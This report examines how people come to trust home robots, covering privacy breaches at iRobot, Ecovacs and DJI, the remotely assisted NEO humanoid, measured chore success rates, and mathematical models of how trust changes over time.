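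In 2020 iRobot was testing development versions of its Roomba J7, a vacuum with a front-facing camera, in people's homes. iRobot sent pictures from the robots to Scale AI, a company that hires workers around the world to label objects in images used to train recognition software. Some of the workers, in Venezuela, posted pictures in private groups on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). At least 15 images leaked, including one of a woman on the toilet and others of a child.

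The story became public in December 2022. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reported that nearly a dozen people who had tested robots for iRobot had come forward. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 images but did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would tell other testers. The testers who came forward had heard nothing from the company.

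iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photos. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, replied in public that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers, and that the company needed such images to train its robots. The general agreement that several testers shared with the magazine did allow iRobot to use their images for machine learning, but it never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. A spokesman said that tests involving labelled images had additional terms. One person's signature also had to cover everybody else in the home.

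The testers disagreed about what iRobot had done wrong. Igor, who worked in IT for a bank, thought the company had disclosed the recording responsibly, and his robot carried a sticker about it. He objected to the poor security that let a contractor export the pictures. Greg, who had tested more than 50 products over a decade, felt iRobot had broken its side of the agreement. His advice to anyone considering a Roomba was "I just wouldn't buy one, flat out." Another tester had liked the robot enough to buy one, though possibly before he knew about the leak. None of them could show distrust by switching off the test robot, because iRobot had not let them keep it.

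Careful shoppers would have had little warning. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that Consumer Reports rated iRobot's vacuums the best for privacy and security in 2021, and that a security firm hired by Mozilla found no problems with another model, the i3, in 2022. Testing the robot and its software would probably not have revealed what a contractor's workers did with the pictures.

### Hijacked Ecovacs vacuums

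Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television with his family in May 2024 when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 began making a noise like a broken-up radio signal. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) recounts that the app showed a stranger using the robot's live camera and remote control. Swenson assumed it was a glitch, changed his password and restarted the robot, which then started shouting racial slurs. He thought of his youngest children, who showered near where the family kept the robot. He switched it off and put it in the garage, where PC Gamer reports it has stayed.

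On the same day, another hijacked X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, a third shouted slurs at a household in El Paso until somebody unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* says the total number of hijacked robots is unclear. Swenson was glad that the hackers had been so loud, since they could have watched his family without anyone knowing. Hackers may therefore have taken over robots in other households without being noticed.

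Ecovacs blamed owners for reusing passwords that had leaked from other websites. This is at best a partial explanation, since the abuse from Swenson's robot resumed after he changed his password. Researchers had also told the company about security problems the year before. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Loosley, 2024) reproduces an October 2024 report by Australia's ABC, whose journalists photographed a consenting owner through his Ecovacs robot without entering the building. They connected to it over Bluetooth from nearby, so this does not show how hijackers got into the American robots.

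ABC also found that Ecovacs itself collected photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI. The company said its users were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme, according to *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. Changing a password to keep strangers out would not have affected what the company received.

### DJI's 7,000 open vacuums

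Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted its security token, a digital key that proved he owned the robot. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries. He could access their live video, microphones, maps of the homes, and IP addresses that gave approximate locations, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that he tested the camera access with a friend and took his findings to the press.

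DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw in a routine review in late January 2026 and that two outside researchers reported it later. It installed fixes automatically on 8 and 10 February. The Verge objected that the first fix did not solve every problem, according to Keller in a retailer's magazine. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

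DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and said the activity it observed came "primarily" from researchers' tests. It also told owners they did not need to do anything, so an owner who missed the news could have had her living room exposed and then secured without noticing either. Reporters followed Azdoufal rather than the other owners, so their accounts do not show how many of those owners put their Romo away or even heard about the flaw.

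DJI later made privacy a selling point of its second model, which Campbell (2026) covered in September in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. In October, DJI added a Local Data Mode that lets the Romo 2 work offline (Wilmot, 2026, *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*). Other brands have had similar problems. In July 2026, *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) described a flaw in SharkNinja's cloud service that could expose cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords on millions of devices.

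### Why a breach differs from a dropped plate

Owners usually can't judge the risk of a breach from experience, as they can judge the risk of a dropped plate by comparing how many plates the robot has dropped with how many it has carried safely. The households in these incidents learned of the danger from a journalist, a company notice or a voice coming out of the vacuum, if they learned of it at all.

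A breach is also evidence about the company more than about the robot's skill. DJI's servers checked ownership incorrectly, which casts doubt on the company's competence at security. iRobot deliberately sent pictures of people's homes to outside workers, so its testers had reason to question its intentions as well. In the 2025 experiment that compared errors with choices, explaining a failure as an error restored more kinds of trust than explaining it as a choice. If the same holds for companies, Angle's argument that iRobot needed the pictures would have restored less trust than admitting a mistake, but nobody has tested this with the people affected.

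Good cleaning cannot offset a breach, because a robot with insecure servers cleans as well as one with secure servers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{insecure}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{secure}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{insecure})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{secure})} \times \frac{P(\text{insecure})}{P(\text{secure})}$$

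A robot is equally likely to clean the floor well a hundred times whether its servers are secure or insecure, so that record should not change how much its owner suspects the servers. A year without any sign of an intruder should reassure her only slightly. Suppose she thinks the servers are equally likely to be secure or insecure, and that an insecure robot would give its owner a visible sign in only 5% of years. After a quiet year, she should lower her estimate that the servers are insecure from 50% to about 49%.

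Her trust is also harder to rebuild through experience, because she cannot test the company's security the way she could test the robot on a chore. Igor monitored the traffic on his home network, but few owners could do that. An offline mode helps by making her less dependent on the company's servers.

Owners of a general-purpose robot would have fewer ways to limit the damage from a leak or hack. Someone who distrusts a robot vacuum's camera can keep the vacuum out of the bedroom or buy a model without a camera. A robot that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher has to see what it is handling, so a breach could reduce the owner's trust in it for every chore, however well it does them. Some makers also have remote operators look into the home with the owner's agreement, which adds people the owner has to trust.

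### How people judge privacy in home robots

Most research on privacy and home robots uses surveys and imagined scenarios, which are weak evidence of what an owner would do after a breach.

*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) tested three features that might make a robot's use of personal data more acceptable: transparency about what it has inferred, user control over what it shares, and proactivity (speaking without being asked). Online, 200 people watched four videos of about two minutes each. In each video, an animated robot analysed data from a person's activity tracker and calendar and discussed the data with the person's human coach. The robot mentioned exercise, and also said that a "date night" might indicate intimate activity. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriately the robot had treated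 privacy and how much they trusted it, using an adapted version of the Trust in Automated Systems Scale.

| Explained its inferences | Asked permission to share | Spoke unprompted | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission raised the average privacy rating by about 1.6 points and the trust rating by about 0.6. The person in the videos always agreed to share everything, so asking did not reduce what the coach learned. Participants apparently valued the chance to refuse even though nobody used it. Explaining the inferences without asking permission did not reliably change the privacy rating, which suggests that a longer privacy notice would do little for an owner who cannot refuse.

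Nilgar and colleagues used only four of the eight possible combinations, so they could not separate the effects of transparency and proactivity. The robot in the last row earned more trust than the one above it, but it both explained more and spoke unprompted. Most participants also assumed the robot belonged to the coach or a third party. People might judge their own robot differently.

Privacy can also affect whether people say they would use a robot. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, described two versions of a fictional robot with the same functions, one more privacy-friendly than the other. People who read about the more privacy-friendly version were more willing to use it. In an earlier survey about social robots in general, the same researchers had found no significant link between people's privacy concerns and their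 intention to use one. Privacy concerns may influence a choice more when they are about a specific product and protecting privacy doesn't make that product less useful.

In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 77% of participants thought that ordinary colour images could violate privacy. They more often considered it safe for a robot to record only distances or the outlines of labelled objects. Many would accept colour images of at most 32 by 32 pixels for basic privacy, and 16 by 16 for stronger protection. Such images might be enough for a robot to steer around a sofa, but probably not to tell a wool jumper from a cotton one. Owners would also have to trust the maker's claim that the robot discarded the detail.

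Some people may worry too little because they misunderstand what a robot can sense. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite interviews about Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks in an office, whose human-like shape misled some people about what it could record. These people did not consider, for example, that it might sense things behind it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* cites preliminary results that customers worried less about privacy with a physical robot than with a system that had no body. A friendly face on a general-purpose robot could therefore make its owner less careful around a camera that captures much more than a robot vacuum's.

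### Worry and continued use

The clearest evidence that a breach stops people from using their robots comes from individual owners such as Swenson. Reports of the three incidents do not give the share of owners who stopped, so it is unclear whether his reaction was typical. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, and would seldom seek out an owner who read about the flaw and kept using the vacuum.

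Privacy researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for a mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do. Many of the 19 Americans interviewed for *Is it always watching?* were interested in having a social robot despite strong concerns about security and privacy. The paper also cites research showing that, for many consumers, the immediate benefits of smart-home devices outweighed privacy concerns. The owner of a robot vacuum sees the clean floor every day, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and she may never learn of it.

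Shoppers may also consider how useful or enjoyable a robot seems. In *Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 198 people watched a video of Amazon's Astro, a wheeled robot that can monitor a home. Their overall trust in it, and how useful, easy to use and enjoyable it seemed, helped predict whether they intended to use it. Ratings of its benevolence and integrity added almost nothing to the prediction, but trust may already have reflected them, and the statistical method tends to drop factors that overlap. The survey did not ask about privacy.

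People's privacy worries may match their behaviour more closely than the privacy paradox suggests. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite an analysis of 166 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, in which privacy concerns affected people's intentions to use online services and their actual use to a similar degree. But people can usually leave a website for free, whereas a Romo owner who stops using the robot has already spent around $2,000 on it and would have to do the vacuuming again.

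Continued use is also poor evidence that an owner still trusts the company. She may not have heard about the breach, or she may believe the company has fixed it. She may also keep the robot but shut the bedroom door, run it only when the children are out, or turn it to face the wall while it charges. An owner who takes these precautions still relies on the robot to clean but trusts it less with what it sees.

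## NEO and the first general-purpose home robots

NEO is a soft-bodied humanoid robot, about 168 centimetres tall, that the American company 1X sells for household chores. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Someone who gives up on a rented NEO after six months will have paid about $3,000, and a buyer could lose far more. Most participants in the earlier home studies, by contrast, got their robots free.

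### What 1X had delivered by December 2026

1X began taking orders for NEO in the autumn of 2025 and promised that the first robots would reach homes in 2026, but it is unclear whether any paying household had received one by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the factory's robots were going to internal testing, including 1X's own home-testing programme, before customer deliveries began. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned to start delivering to private customers by the end of the year.

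The title of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) says that humanoids have finally come to people's flats, but the article, from late October, describes NEO only as already on sale. Buyers can wait a long time for a robot they have paid for, as Jibo's supporters did. No accounts from paying owners of NEO seem to have appeared, so it is too early to say whether they trust it or even like it.

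### What NEO does alone and when an operator helps

From the first day, NEO is supposed to open the door for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. Owners give it chores by voice or through an app. If it cannot do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session in which a remote operator, whom 1X calls an Expert, guides it through the job.

These sessions also help train the robot. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the first robots will depend partly on operators, and that 1X's AI will learn from the variety of homes the robots work in. A roboticist interviewed for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that somebody usually steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings so that the robot can do the task. A single family is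 unlikely to book hundreds of sessions for one chore, so NEO's progress in one home probably depends on recordings from many others.

A buyer who uses the operators therefore gives 1X training material as well as money. Before agreeing, she would need to know how long 1X keeps the recordings, who else may see them and whether she can withdraw them later. iRobot's agreement with its testers did not make clear who would see the pictures.

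1X gives owners some control over what an operator can see and do. Particle News reports that the owner must authorise a session, and The Robot Report describes no-go zones for the robot and software that blurs people's faces. But blurring faces doesn't hide the clothes an operator is folding or the address on a parcel he is moving. A no-go zone around the bedroom protects the owner's privacy there but also stops the robot from making the bed.

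### NEO since the 2025 test

When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. In other early demonstrations, NEO worked slowly, had trouble with balance and showed limited autonomy, according to a summary by Particle News. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that NEO did not appear to be working autonomously when 1X showed it watering plants.

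NEO's software and hardware have both changed since the Journal's test. 1X has announced a "world model", which derives the robot's movements from a model trained to generate video, and says that NEO can now produce and carry out its own actions in countless situations. By July 2026 it had also shown new hands that sense touch and control their force. Vargas (2026) pointed out in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands would still need reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In October, Компьютерра was still describing an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

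The Journal's result is too old to show what NEO can do now. 1X does not seem to have published success rates for individual chores, so the best figures are for other robots.

### How often robots finish a chore

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran the largest test in homes. In September 2026 it reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the test, gives the results for each chore. The last column of the table is an estimate based on those results.

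| Chore | What counted as success | Successful trials | Estimated success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
| All three | – | 237 of 420 (56%) | – |

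Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore. A towel that the robot folded but did not put in the basket counted as a failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The robot also had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

Under such a rule, a chore with more items is harder to complete. If the robot handles each of $n$ items correctly with the same probability $r$, independently of the others, it completes the whole chore with probability

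$$P = r^n, \quad\text{so}\quad r = P^{1/n}$$

A 40% success rate for tidying a room with 14 toys implies a success rate of about 94% for each toy. By this estimate, the robot was more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, even though its tidying score was much lower. The estimate is rough because one fall or safety stop would make the robot fail on all the remaining items.

An owner might be happy with a room with one toy still on the floor, so Figure's rule may understate how useful the robot would be to her. But she would have to check the room to find out what was left. The rule also treats very different failures alike. She can pick up a forgotten toy in a few seconds, but if somebody had to stop the robot for safety, she could become unwilling to leave it alone with any chore.

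The conditions helped the robot in some respects. Figure had trained it on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. The company also used a separate version of its model for each chore. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented the homes, which suggests that no families were living in them. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), but Figure ran it and published the results itself.

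The test also included a model that learned the same chores without first training on Figure's large collection of recordings of people's behaviour. It succeeded in 35 of 420 trials, or about 8%. The recordings evidently made a large difference, which gives some reason to expect further progress.

If an owner asked for all three chores every day, and the results were independent, the robot would at these rates finish all three on only about 17% of days, but at least one on more than 90%. She might reasonably come to rely on it to make the bed while still tidying the toys herself.

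Robots are further from doing other household chores reliably. In February, Rivière and Denain graded six of these chores on a five-step scale, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", based on the best robot they could find for each.

| Chore | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
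| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots load dishwashers and wipe surfaces, but none cleans a whole kitchen |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on leaves and the floor |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
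| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |

None of the chores reached either of the two grades for work outside the laboratory. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot priced at around $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. They also show that reliability depends on the setting. Robots from the company DYNA folded over 200,000 uniform towels for commercial customers in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable quality. Figure's robot had to fold unfamiliar towels on unfamiliar surfaces, and its estimated success rate is 89% per towel.

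### Good at the piano, bad at the dishes

A person may soon own a robot whose skills are as uneven as those in the table, and she will not always be able to tell from appearances which tasks it does well. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Its official score was 71 out of 100 because this test, unlike Figure's, gave credit for partial progress.

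In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra played the right melody on a toy piano and gave the correct sum on an abacus every time. Yet in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Robots with specific training do better, and Figure has shown one loading a dishwasher. An owner could still badly misjudge how a robot will handle a new chore. Most people would think putting a dish in a rack is easier than playing a tune, and in laboratory experiments people readily extended their trust from a hard task to one that seemed easier. An owner would therefore have to learn the robot's abilities one chore at a time.

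### When an update changes the robot

She may also have to learn them more than once. 1X says that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, and recent tests suggest how large such a change could be. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which the robotics company XDOF has real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. The average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra in control and 41.2% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Models had failed to spread out a T-shirt in all 143 earlier valid attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded.

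Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump across five benchmarks. By November 2026 the best system succeeded at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. If a robot's maker had adopted a model like these, an owner who decided in September that she couldn't trust the robot with clothes might trust it too little by December. Unlike the Roomba users in Atlanta, NEO's owners could be right to think their robot is still learning.

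A robot's average success rate across 16 tasks can double while its success rate on one of them falls, and an owner who has just stopped watching that task is especially unlikely to expect the drop. If she has seen her robot load the dishwasher correctly 59 times in a row, she can rule out an error rate above about 5%, by the rule that applied to Temi's reminders. But if an update then changes how the robot grips glasses, those loads may no longer count as evidence. After five correct loads with the new software, she can rule out only an error rate above 45%.

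Disregarding a robot's whole track record after every update would be too cautious. Figure trained a separate version of its model for each chore, starting from a common base. In a robot built that way, a new version for towels would not affect bed-making, but a new base could change how the robot does every chore. The owner can't tell from the robot's behaviour on the first morning which chores an update affects, so the maker would need to tell her, ideally with success rates from before and after.

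### Who loaded the dishwasher?

When remote operators are involved, an owner who finds a job well done may not know whether to credit the robot or a person. None of the robots in the earlier home studies posed this problem to the same extent.

Suppose a family's robot loads the dishwasher 20 times in its first month, and the owner finds that 18 of the loads were done well. She estimates its success rate at 90% and begins going to bed before it finishes. But an operator steered the robot for 15 of the loads, all of them good. The robot did the other five alone and got three right, so its own success rate was 60%.

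More generally, let $s$ be the success rate the owner sees and $h$ the share of loads that an operator steers. If operators always succeed, the robot's own success rate is

$$r = \frac{s-h}{1-h}$$

| Share of loads steered by an operator | Success rate the owner sees | Robot's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |

An owner could see the same 18 good loads from a robot that succeeds nine times in ten or from one that always fails on its own, because a person may have been controlling it. Watching more loads would not help her tell which robot she has unless she also knew who was in control each time.

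The confusion can also make her think the robot has got worse when it has improved a great deal. Suppose the operator's 15 sessions help 1X train the robot, and its own success rate rises from 60% to 80%. 1X then withdraws the operator. In the second month the owner should expect 16 good loads out of 20, two fewer than before, and she could easily blame the latest update.

An operator might also watch the robot work and take over only when it is about to drop something. It is then hard to tell how much credit for the finished task belongs to the robot. If the operator prevents most mistakes, they won't appear in the owner's record, even though she needs to know about them before letting the robot work unaided. A fair record would include each time a person took control and why.

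NEO's owners should be better informed than the woman in this example, because they book and authorise the sessions themselves. But a husband who comes home to a clean kitchen may not know that his wife booked a session, and even she may not know how much the operator did. In *1X Announces NEO Home Robot with AI Learning Capabilities for 2026 Delivery*, denysvitali describes the Expert as someone who can "remotely supervise" the robot, which could mean anything from watching it to steering every movement. Rivière and Denain, who study robots professionally, could say only that NEO's plant watering did not appear to be autonomous.

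Who did the work also determines what the owner is relying on. If NEO loaded the dishwasher by itself, she has learned something about its skill, but if an operator controlled it, she has learned about 1X's staff, whom the company may not always be willing or able to pay. If NEO needs an operator to do the dishes well, she is in much the same position as a family whose Moxie talked only as long as its maker paid for the servers.

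A robot's own report can be wrong even when no operator is involved. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grasping software reports picking up a blue cup while its wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The paper proposes that after each step, robots check both the physical result and whether it satisfies what the user wanted. The first check would catch the missed cup. The second is harder, since a robot can put every plate in the rack without recognizing that one is hand-painted and should never go in the dishwasher.

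### Evidence from months of use

No independent study seems to have followed a general-purpose robot in ordinary homes for months. Researchers could hardly have studied NEO's paying customers yet, since 1X planned its first deliveries to them for the end of 2026. 1X's home testing is internal, and Figure's trials measured how well a robot did three chores, not how people felt about living with it.

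The longest relevant deployments are in workplaces. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though unusual situations often required a remote operator. Unlike people at home, office workers don't have to decide whether to leave the robot alone with their children or dishes.

If researchers recruit households as the first NEOs arrive, six-month results could appear in mid-2027 at the earliest. The researchers would have to ask about trust separately for each chore and record the software version and what any operator did during each run. Researchers studying the Roomba only needed to know which rooms it had cleaned and whether anyone had stayed to watch.

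## The common course of trust across the cases

Six of the home studies recorded how people's use and opinion of a robot changed while they lived with it. The table below leaves out Jibo and Moxie because their makers, not their owners, decided when those robots would stop working.

| Robot | Homes | Duration | What researchers measured | Course over time | Share that stopped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
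| Roomba, Atlanta | 30 | 6 months | Ratings, floor plans, lists of activities | Hopes for the whole house, heavy early use, then a few rooms | Unknown, but at least 2 homes | Breakdowns, tidying before each run |
| Roomba, Switzerland | 9 | 6 months | Ratings, interviews, cleaning diaries | Good first run, then falling usefulness | 2 of 9 | Door sills, early disappointment |
| Karotz | 70 | Up to 6 months | Questionnaires, interviews with 21 people | Ratings fell, then rose | Up to 14 of the 21 interviewees | Awkward at first, of little use later |
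| Hobbit | 18 | 3 weeks | Logs, questionnaires, interviews | Use concentrated on functions that worked | Too short to tell | Unreliable functions |
| Telepresence robot | 4 | 7 months | Monthly interviews | Different for each person | 1 of 4 | Trouble operating it, no clear use |
| Luka | 20 | 4 years | Interviews | Use fell sharply after the first year | 1 of 19 gave it away, most others hardly used it | Children outgrew it |

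None of these studies focused mainly on trust, so the table mostly shows reliance and acceptance. The shares that stopped using their robot are also hard to compare, because some Karotz interviewees may have left the study but kept using the robot. The Swiss figure would have been 33% instead of 22% if Fink and colleagues had counted the 71-year-old woman who stopped after about three months.

### What recurs

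Most owners began with broad hopes and ended up with a few uses. Atlanta households kept the Roomba to the busiest rooms, Karotz became a radio and alarm clock, and Hobbit's users mostly moved it around and played its music and games. This narrowing is the best evidence in the home studies that trust comes to vary by task, but it is imperfect because people also dropped uses that worked well but they didn't need.

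Disappointment usually came between the hopes and the narrowing, and it did not always require a failure. When one Swiss family first switched on its Roomba, the eight-year-old daughter folded her arms and went up to her room because she had expected a robot with arms and a head. An adult who hoped for a clean house may be similarly disappointed if only the kitchen is clean, even if the robot does everything its maker promised.

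After that, households either settled into a routine or gradually stopped using their robots, and many seem to have been moving toward one of these outcomes quite early. Fink and colleagues thought some households had more or less decided whether to keep using the robot after the first try, while others wavered for two months or longer. Little changed in the last four months of their study.

Interest in robots also fades outside the home. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) cites studies in museums, shopping malls and schools where people's engagement dipped or changed once the robot was no longer new. Few of those studies followed the same people across encounters, so the home studies are better evidence of how one person's view changes.

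The narrowing may be less permanent with a general-purpose robot. A Roomba that could not cross a door sill in March still could not cross it in August, so its owner had no reason to try again. Someone who has stopped giving her robot the laundry would have a reason to try again after a software update, so the list of chores she trusts it with could grow as well as shrink. No study has yet followed a household through such a change.

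### Why the cases differ

People became disappointed with the Roomba later than with Karotz, probably because the Roomba's first task was easier. It filled its bin in fifteen minutes on a dusty floor, and people's ratings rose. Its limits became clear only when it had to deal with cables and rugs week after week. Karotz owners had to install applications and understand a foreign language before they got much out of the robot, and their ratings fell early. Unlike the Roomba's ratings in the Swiss study, Karotz's later recovered, probably in large part because disappointed users dropped out.

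People also gave up a robot more readily when they had another easy way to do what it did. A phone could replace Karotz, but people without a Roomba had to vacuum by hand, and some of Hobbit's users had no good alternative for picking things up.

Routines formed at very different speeds. In the week-long trial of Misty II, Xu and colleagues describe a child who did the robot's morning activity at about the same time every weekday. Getting ready for school happens at a fixed time, but vacuuming can be put off, and one Atlanta household did not start using its robot vacuum regularly until the fifth month. With the telepresence robot, participants talked about a settled routine most often in the fifth or sixth month, perhaps because one organised session a month gives people few chances to form a habit.

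The robots also differed in how much upkeep they needed. Roombas broke down more often when their owners neglected them, while Luka needed so little upkeep that families could stop using it without having to decide whether to get rid of it.

### A numerical model of changing trust

Home studies measured opinions weeks or months apart, so they can't show how much one broken glass changes trust after twenty safe trips. Researchers try to answer such questions with mathematical models that update a trust score after every success or failure. Guo and Yang (2020) designed the model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* to match three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its level a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with repeated use.

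The model keeps two running totals for each person. The total $a$ stands for her reasons to trust the robot and $b$ for her reasons to doubt it. Her predicted trust, between 0 and 1, is

$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a fixed weight $w_s$ to $a$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$, usually larger, to $b$. The starting values of $a$ and $b$ represent what she believes before she sees the robot do anything. $T$ is the average of a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. This distribution narrows as $a$ and $b$ grow, so the model also represents how settled her trust is.

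Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner starts with $a=4$ and $b=2$, and that each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 5.

| Moment | $a$ | $b$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first glass | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After 20 safe trips | 24 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one broken glass | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |
| After 60 more safe trips | 84 | 7 | 0.92 |

One failure cancels the effect of many successes. The number of successes needed to undo it follows from the totals just before the failure:

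$$n = \frac{w_f}{w_s} \times \frac{a}{b} = 5 \times \frac{24}{2} = 60$$

If the robot carries three glasses a day, the owner's trust recovers in 20 days. If the robot failed at a chore it does twice a year, such as washing the windows, recovery would take 30 years. The owner would need another reason to trust it with the windows again, such as evidence that its maker had fixed the fault.

The timing of the failure matters too. If the robot had broken the first glass, her trust would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.36, about twice the drop that a broken glass caused after 20 safe trips. The Atlanta households seem to contradict this, since they forgave early accidents, believing the robot was still learning. In the model's terms, they gave early failures a low weight. Guo and Yang's model cannot represent this because its weights stay the same from the first trial to the last.

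Over a long period, a robot that succeeds with a constant probability $r$ brings trust to

$$T_{\infty} = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With the weights in the example, an owner's trust in a robot that succeeds 95% of the time ends up at only 0.79. If this means she expects it to succeed 79% of the time, she undertrusts it, and more experience will not correct her. But if 0.79 also reflects how much she minds a broken glass, her caution may be sensible.

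### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people with an average age of 24. Each had used a joystick to control four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats, with help from an automatic detector that made mistakes. The 100 trials took about an hour, and participants rated their trust after each one.

To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The model with the 0.139 error was somewhat disadvantaged because Guo and Yang removed its information about how often people intervened.

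An error of 0.072 is small, but the people whose trust the model was predicting regularly supplied new ratings. The error rose to 0.085 when they gave a rating only every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 when they gave one every two trials. Guo and Yang do not report how well a much simpler rule would have done, such as assuming that trust stays at the person's last rating. That rule might have done about as well, because most people's trust soon levelled off.

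Most participants' trust moved roughly as the model predicted, but some people's swung up and down much more, and four reported almost no trust throughout. The Swiss participant who believed that nobody cleaned as well as she did might have belonged with those four.

Most trust models for robots have been tested only in simulations or laboratories. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested such a model in an experiment. About half of the models estimate how much a person trusts a robot, while most of the rest let the robot judge how far to trust a person or another robot. Researchers tested 55 of the 101 only in computer simulations and another 30 with physical robots, mostly in laboratories. The review sorts the papers into eight areas of use, which include reconnaissance and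 self-driving cars but not housework.

Vinanzi and colleagues found no agreed way to judge the models. Most papers compared a robot that used a trust model with the same robot without one, which does not show whether another model would have done better. They counted only two papers that tested their model against other researchers' methods, though they overlooked Guo and Yang's comparison. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues had already complained in 2020 that most models were built for one kind of robot or task and could not be compared.

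### What the model leaves out in a home

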